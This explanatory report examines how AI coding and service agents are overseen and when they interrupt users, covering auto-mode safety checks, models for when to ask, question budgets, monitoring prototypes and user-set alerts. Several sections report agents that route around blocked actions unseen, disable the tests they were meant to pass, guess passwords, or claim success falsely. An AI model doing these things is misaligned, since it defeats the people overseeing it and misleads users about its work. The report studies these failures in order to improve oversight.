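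Auto mode was optional at first. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, except under a configuration that meets US health-privacy rules. Users can still choose to approve each action themselves.

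Sending blocks to Claude first keeps false alarms away from the user. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. With the error rates from Anthropic's earlier evaluation, the check would block about eight of the dangerous actions and about 40 safe ones. If all 48 blocks produced a prompt, five in six would be false alarms, and users would have reason to start clicking through these prompts too. Instead, a false alarm usually means only that Claude has to make one more attempt.

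It is less certain that people will read the remaining prompts more carefully. They have less opportunity to habituate to rare prompts, and in the phone-app experiment people responded better after a day or more without warnings. But Yan also tested a version in which an AI model let eight of the 18 actions through and asked people about the other ten, including all seven that went too far. The 44 people in this group blocked 53.9% of those seven, no more than the group that had to approve everything. This is only weak evidence about coding agents, because a programmer would see a much larger drop than from 18 prompts to ten. It does show that people may still approve actions that go too far when a check correctly selects them for review.

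*The Fog of Warnings* suggests making these rare prompts look different from the routine messages people dismiss. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* supports showing both the command and what it would do, such as which files it would delete.

### What users no longer see

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. Users no longer have to approve each edit and routine command, but they may also not hear about a blocked action if Claude finds another way to do the job.

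The old prompts were a poor safeguard, but they showed users what the agent was doing as it worked. One programmer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues found it hard to understand an agent's work from the final result alone. Users who have not followed the work may also be less able to judge the agent's next plan or notice that it has misunderstood the task.

Users can still look through the session record, which works like a silent alert, but many may not. In Wu and colleagues' survey, only 20% of developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions. Most reviewed the code instead, which may not show that an agent deleted a database or sent a file to the wrong place. Like the officers on the Royal Majesty, users could take the absence of a prompt as a sign that all is well, but it shows only that the check found nothing to stop.

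Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. Its study suggests that ordinary permission prompts are a poor way to do this, especially late in a long session. Willison prefers to run agents where they cannot reach data or tools that could cause harm. For example, an agent working on a copy of a database cannot erase the original, even if the check and the user both approve the wrong command.

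## AI agents that decide when to ask

An agent may need its user's input even when there is no danger, for example to choose between two readings of an instruction or to settle a detail the user never mentioned, such as a page layout or file format. If it asks about every choice, the user gains little from handing over the work, but if it never asks, it will sometimes spend hours building the wrong thing. Some researchers therefore want the agent to estimate whether each question is worth the interruption.

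### Acting, asking or waiting

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) sets out a rule for when an agent should ask. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft program that scanned each email a person opened and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut could then fill in an appointment, ask whether the person wanted one, or do nothing.

The choice depends on p(G|E), the probability that the person has the goal G given the evidence E, and on a utility from 0 to 1 for each possible outcome. The utilities here are invented:

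| | Person wants an appointment | Person does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Wait | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The expected utility of each option is the average of its two values, weighted by how likely each case is. Writing *p* for p(G|E):

act = *p*

ask = 0.8*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*) = 0.6 + 0.2*p*

wait = 0.2*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*) = 0.8 − 0.6*p*

The program takes the option with the highest value. With these numbers, it waits when *p* is below 25%, asks between 25% and 75%, and acts above 75%. It asks in the middle range because an unwanted question does less harm than an unwanted action, but if the user wants the action, it is better to act without asking first.

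The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted action is worse for someone absorbed in another task, so the program should be more certain before it acts. Someone in a hurry loses more if the program fails to help. If being in a hurry reduces the utility of wrongly waiting from 0.2 to 0, LookOut should start asking at 20% instead of 25%.

The rule also depends on an accurate probability estimate. Horvitz first trained LookOut on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. If only a tenth of someone's real messages are relevant, a program trained on an even split will put the chance at 50% when it is actually 10%, and will ask when it should wait. LookOut kept learning from each user's behaviour, which could correct the error over time.

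### Is the question worth three minutes?

An agent in the middle of a task often faces a simpler choice, between checking an assumption with the user and carrying on. Asking is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the probability that the assumption is wrong, *L* is the time the mistake would cost, and *c* is the cost of the interruption.

Suppose an interruption takes three minutes of the user's time, including the time to get back to other work. If there is a 5% chance of a mistake that takes 40 minutes to repair, the average loss is two minutes, so the agent should carry on. If the same chance applies to a mistake that loses 600 minutes, the average loss is 30 minutes, so it should ask. The break-even probability is 7.5% for the smaller mistake and 0.5% for the larger one.

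An error in the agent's own estimate can reverse either answer:

| Cost of the mistake | Agent's estimate | What the agent does | True probability | True average loss | Average cost of the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 min | 5% | Carries on | 20% | 8 min | 5 min |
| 600 min | 5% | Asks | 0.2% | 1.2 min | 1.8 min |
| 600 min | 0.4% | Carries on | 5% | 30 min | 27 min |

An agent that is unsure of its estimate should lean towards asking when the stakes are high, because a needless question wastes at most three minutes, while failing to ask a necessary one can waste far more. If the agent considers 0.4% and 5% equally plausible, the average of 2.7% still gives an expected loss of about 16 minutes from not asking.

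The calculation assumes that the user's answer prevents the mistake. If users caught only 13.6% of mistakes, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, asking about the 600-minute loss would save about four minutes on average, barely more than the interruption takes.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) tested three models from late 2025 that succeeded at 22% to 35% of their tasks, and found that all three systematically overestimated their chances of success. In the paper's opening example, an agent estimates a 72% chance of success before writing any code and 78% partway through.

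How much an agent's overconfidence harms the rule depends on the ratio between the true risk and the estimate. Suppose an agent that succeeds 35% of the time estimates 72%. It puts its risk of failure at 28% instead of 65%, too low by a factor of just over two. If an interruption takes three minutes, this error changes the decision to ask only for mistakes that take about 5 to 11 minutes to repair. An agent that puts a rare danger at 1 in 1,000 when it is 1 in 20 makes a smaller error in percentage points, but its estimate is too low by a factor of 50.

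### Waiting for a break in the work

A worthwhile question can still come at a bad moment. *Oasis* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2010) describes software that holds a notification until the person reaches a breakpoint, a boundary between two steps of their work. For a programmer, switching from editing code to compiling it might be a fine breakpoint, moving to another file a medium one, and leaving the program for a media player a coarse one. The software detects breakpoints from what people do on the computer, so it doesn't need body sensors.

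Sixteen students tested it during two-hour tasks. Half programmed image filters and the others drew up plans for a leisure space. Each student received 16 notifications, eight about the task and eight of general interest. The software showed the notifications immediately in one condition and at the next breakpoint in the other.

Delivering notifications at breakpoints reduced frustration by 20% and reaction time, the time people took to acknowledge a notification, by 25%. This delayed notifications by about 90 seconds on average. Reaction time does not include that delay, so people probably still received the information later. Iqbal and Bailey also measured how long people took to resume their work, but neither this account nor their 2007 report, *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling*, lists an improvement in that time.

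The software detected only 59% of breakpoints in programming and 52% in diagram editing, and could not reliably tell the three kinds apart. The kind of breakpoint matters because students preferred to get notifications about the task while they were still working on it, and general news after they had left it.

A 90-second delay can also waste an agent's time. The agent loses that time if it stops, and may have to redo work if it builds on the doubtful assumption. It could avoid both by working on a part of the task that doesn't depend on the answer.

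### A budget for questions

Designers can also limit how often an agent asks. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (October 2026), Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues tested interruption budgets, which cap the number of optional questions in each task. They set limits of one to three questions for customer service, where agents otherwise asked an average of 2.84. Identity checks and confirmations that company policy requires do not count toward the limit. Once an agent has used up its budget, the software blocks further optional questions and the agent has to proceed without the answers.

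Counting questions treats a useful one and a pointless one alike, so Zhang and colleagues also measured how much attention each question takes:

cost = 1 + (1 − *r*/20) + (1 − *v*/10)

Here *r* is a score out of 20 for how easy the question is to understand and answer, and *v* is a score out of 10 for how useful the answer is likely to be. An AI model assigns both scores. If a shopping agent asks for the customer's size, the question might score 18 and 9, for a cost of 1.2. If it asks for a price that is already on the product page, the question might score 18 and 1, for a cost of 2.

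Two annotators compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions and judged which was more tiring. Excluding ties, the formula matched their judgments 75% of the time, while the length of the questions predicted them little better than chance. Pointless questions therefore seem more of a burden than long ones, although the annotators were reading transcripts and did not have to answer the questions.

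The main experiment covered shopping and customer support for shops, airlines and telecoms. It tested eight models: GPT-6-Astra, GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1, GPT-OSS-120B, Grok-4.6, Grok-4.3, Llama-4-Maverick and Llama-3.3-70B. Another AI model played the customer and revealed preferences only when the agent asked.

| Questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Fall in task score, from 49.4 out of 100 | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
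|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 points | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 points | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 points | 80% |

Agents kept 86% to 94% of their total score under these budgets, but Zhang and colleagues point out that this figure overstates their performance, because agents earned much of the score without asking anything. The last column is the fairer measure. Just telling agents to ask sparingly cut the cost by only 16%.

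Some models asked much better questions than others. On telecoms tasks without a limit, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. In another test, each model checked its proposed questions against a record of what the customer had already said. This reduced the demand on attention by another 13% and lowered the score by less than a point. Without the record, the check made results slightly worse for the same demand on attention.

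A cap on questions does not by itself account for what is at stake. An agent allowed one question may use it on the 40-minute risk and have none left for the 600-minute one. Exempting compulsory confirmations from the cap helps only with dangers that someone has listed in advance. Agents can also ask too little without a cap. In the shopping tasks, agents with no limit found out only 31% of what the customer had left unsaid.

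Real customers may also volunteer more than these simulated ones. With GPT-6-Astra and a budget of one question, the reviewed version gained 11.7 points when customers disclosed only what it asked about, but lost 2.5 points under the original instructions for simulated customers. A company would need to test different budgets with its own customers before choosing one.

### Looking in on a background task

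*Calm Agent*, a design proposal by Jin, Fu and colleagues (November 2026), focuses on the user's visits to a task instead of the agent's questions. A task might run for hours while the user checks on it for a few seconds at a time. It should keep running between visits, and the user should be able to return without rereading a long conversation.

At any time, users can delegate (set or change the goal in ordinary language), adjust the task with a control such as a pause button, or check its state without giving an instruction. The agent can request attention when it lacks essential information or needs a decision, and the user can respond in any of these three ways.

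Their prototype, Orvlet, shows each task as a small label at the edge of the screen, which fades after three seconds without activity. If the agent has a question, it appears there and stays until the user reads or dismisses it. The question doesn't move the cursor out of the document the user is typing in. This is negotiated interruption, in the terms used for warships.

Jin and colleagues illustrate Orvlet with tasks such as playing music and comparing share prices, and report no user study. Their examples are also low-stakes, since a question about music can wait an hour without much harm. Honeywell's volunteers left quiet messages unread when they were busy, and a user absorbed in writing might do the same with a question that is delaying important work. Jin and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with what to do when several agents need attention at once.

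Many waits for an agent are too short for the user to settle into other work. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), Pu, Cai and colleagues interviewed 12 people who used agents daily. Those who watched the agent felt they were wasting time, while those who switched to something else lost their focus and often stayed away longer than they meant to.

In October 2026 the researchers reported a test of Sidecar, a second chat panel beside the agent's own. Users can ask it about the work in progress without changing it. Sidecar also lists choices the agent has made that the instructions did not cover, and suggests ideas to explore. Sixteen employees of a large technology company either made videos or built small web tools, each doing one task with Sidecar and one without.

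| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait | 76 s | 72 s |
| Waits during which the person left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Waiting time spent on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Fragmented attention (median, out of 7) | 6 | 3 |
| Progress made while waiting (median, out of 7) | 2 | 5 |
| Mental demand (median, out of 7) | 2.5 | 5 |

People stayed with the task but found it more demanding, partly because they had to work out how each suggestion related to what the agent was doing. Suggestions about steps too far ahead were the most tiring. The sessions were short, and five people said they were interested in the panel partly because it was new, so people might use it less after a few weeks.

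While the agent was still working, six people used Sidecar to catch unwanted choices it had made without asking them. A list of assumptions can therefore make up for some missing questions if the user reads it.

### Agents that do not know they are wrong

The main objection to letting agents decide when to ask is that an agent unaware of its mistake will see no reason to. Horvitz's rule doesn't help if the agent estimates the probability of a mistake as near zero, and neither does allowing it more questions.

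Strong evidence supports this objection. *FeatureArc* (2026) tested coding agents that added to a program in stages. After a failed stage, the agents did not notice the earlier error 94.9% of the time. When an agent finished with its own tests passing, its code passed the benchmark's hidden tests only 52.7% of the time, or 24.5% if the previous stage had failed.

*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) offers an explanation based on tests in business software. The agent got an error message immediately when it used a wrong field name, but usually got no feedback when it broke a company policy. It almost always reported success, whether or not its solution was correct.

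Agents also overlook gaps in their instructions. In *iPrefBench* (2026), the best agent asked for 44.3% of the details that only the user knew. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), where agents used computers on people's behalf, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of information tasks. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, 24% were about something the user had left out and 53% were about something the user had already stated.

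An agent can get the right result without asking a question it should have asked, and an evaluator who looks only at results won't notice. *EgoUseBench* (2026) reviewed 78 successful runs in which an agent had to work out which item a user meant. In 69 of them, the agent picked the right item while at least one other still fitted the request.

Training can improve matters when the gap is in the instructions. Agents trained with *CLEAT* (2026), a method that teaches them the value of a question, asked about 85.6% of vague instructions. They judged correctly whether an instruction needed a question 84% of the time. Such training needs a measure that an agent cannot satisfy by asking about everything, and *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) proposes one called Ask-F1:

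Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the agent's questions that are relevant to a real obstacle, and recall is the share of obstacles that its questions resolve. If an agent asks four questions, three of them relevant, and resolves three of six obstacles, it scores 0.6. If it asks 30 questions, six of them relevant, and resolves all six obstacles, it scores only 0.33.

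Some agents fail to ask for help even when they have evidence that they need it. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models software repair tasks and then broke something in the environment, for example by making the source folder read-only. In the cases that needed outside help, the models gathered enough evidence to show this in 98.6% of runs, yet in a third they continued until they had used all 80 permitted steps. In some runs, they guessed passwords or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass.

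This failure was much easier to fix. When Chen and colleagues gave the agents a tool for handing a problem to a person, with instructions for using it, the share that ran out of steps fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. One model rarely used the tool, so they added a monitor that prompted it to review the remaining work when signs of a dead end appeared. With the monitor, the model's success rate after the fault was repaired rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

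Both remedies rely on an error message or other visible sign of trouble, and a program that runs but is wrong doesn't produce one. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested agents on chains of 20 programming requests, in which later work built on any unnoticed mistake. When reviewing code, agents could barely tell correct code from incorrect code, and starting afresh did not help by itself. A single outside warning that something was wrong recovered part of the loss. A person or an independent test therefore has to check the work at times the agent does not choose.

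### Alerts that people set for themselves

One way to arrange this is user-initiated notification, which Guerlain and Bullemer proposed in 1996 for operators of chemical plants and similar processes. Engineers set a plant's permanent alarms to warn of unsafe conditions, but an operator may be waiting for a tank to reach a safe level before taking the next step. An operator with hundreds of readings to follow can easily miss that moment.

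*Method and Apparatus for User-Initiated Alarms in Process Control System* (Guerlain, 2002), a patent that Honeywell filed in December 1996, describes reminders that operators had invented for themselves. Operators left the door of a chart recorder open to remind themselves to watch it. Some bypassed the security controls and changed the plant's safety limits so that an alarm would sound when they wanted it. They could then forget to change the limits back, or fail to tell the next shift.

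The patent gives operators a form for setting temporary alerts without changing the permanent alarms. The operator chooses a reading, the value to watch for, how often to check it and how long the alert should last. The alert can be a message, a graph or a beep. Operators can also combine conditions, such as a tank being half full and its contents reaching 90°C. A list of current alerts shows the next shift what the last one was watching. Guerlain (2002), in *Human-Automation Interaction Strategies*, reports that this and related techniques had worked in petrochemical, medical and military settings, but gives no measurements.

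Users of AI agents could set alerts in the same way, for example to hear when an agent changes a file outside the project, spends more than $20 or has worked for an hour without passing a new test. Software outside the agent would have to check these conditions so that the alerts did not depend on the agent noticing a problem. The user would still have to think of the right condition beforehand, since an alert about files outside the project would not reveal a wrong assumption in the code inside it.
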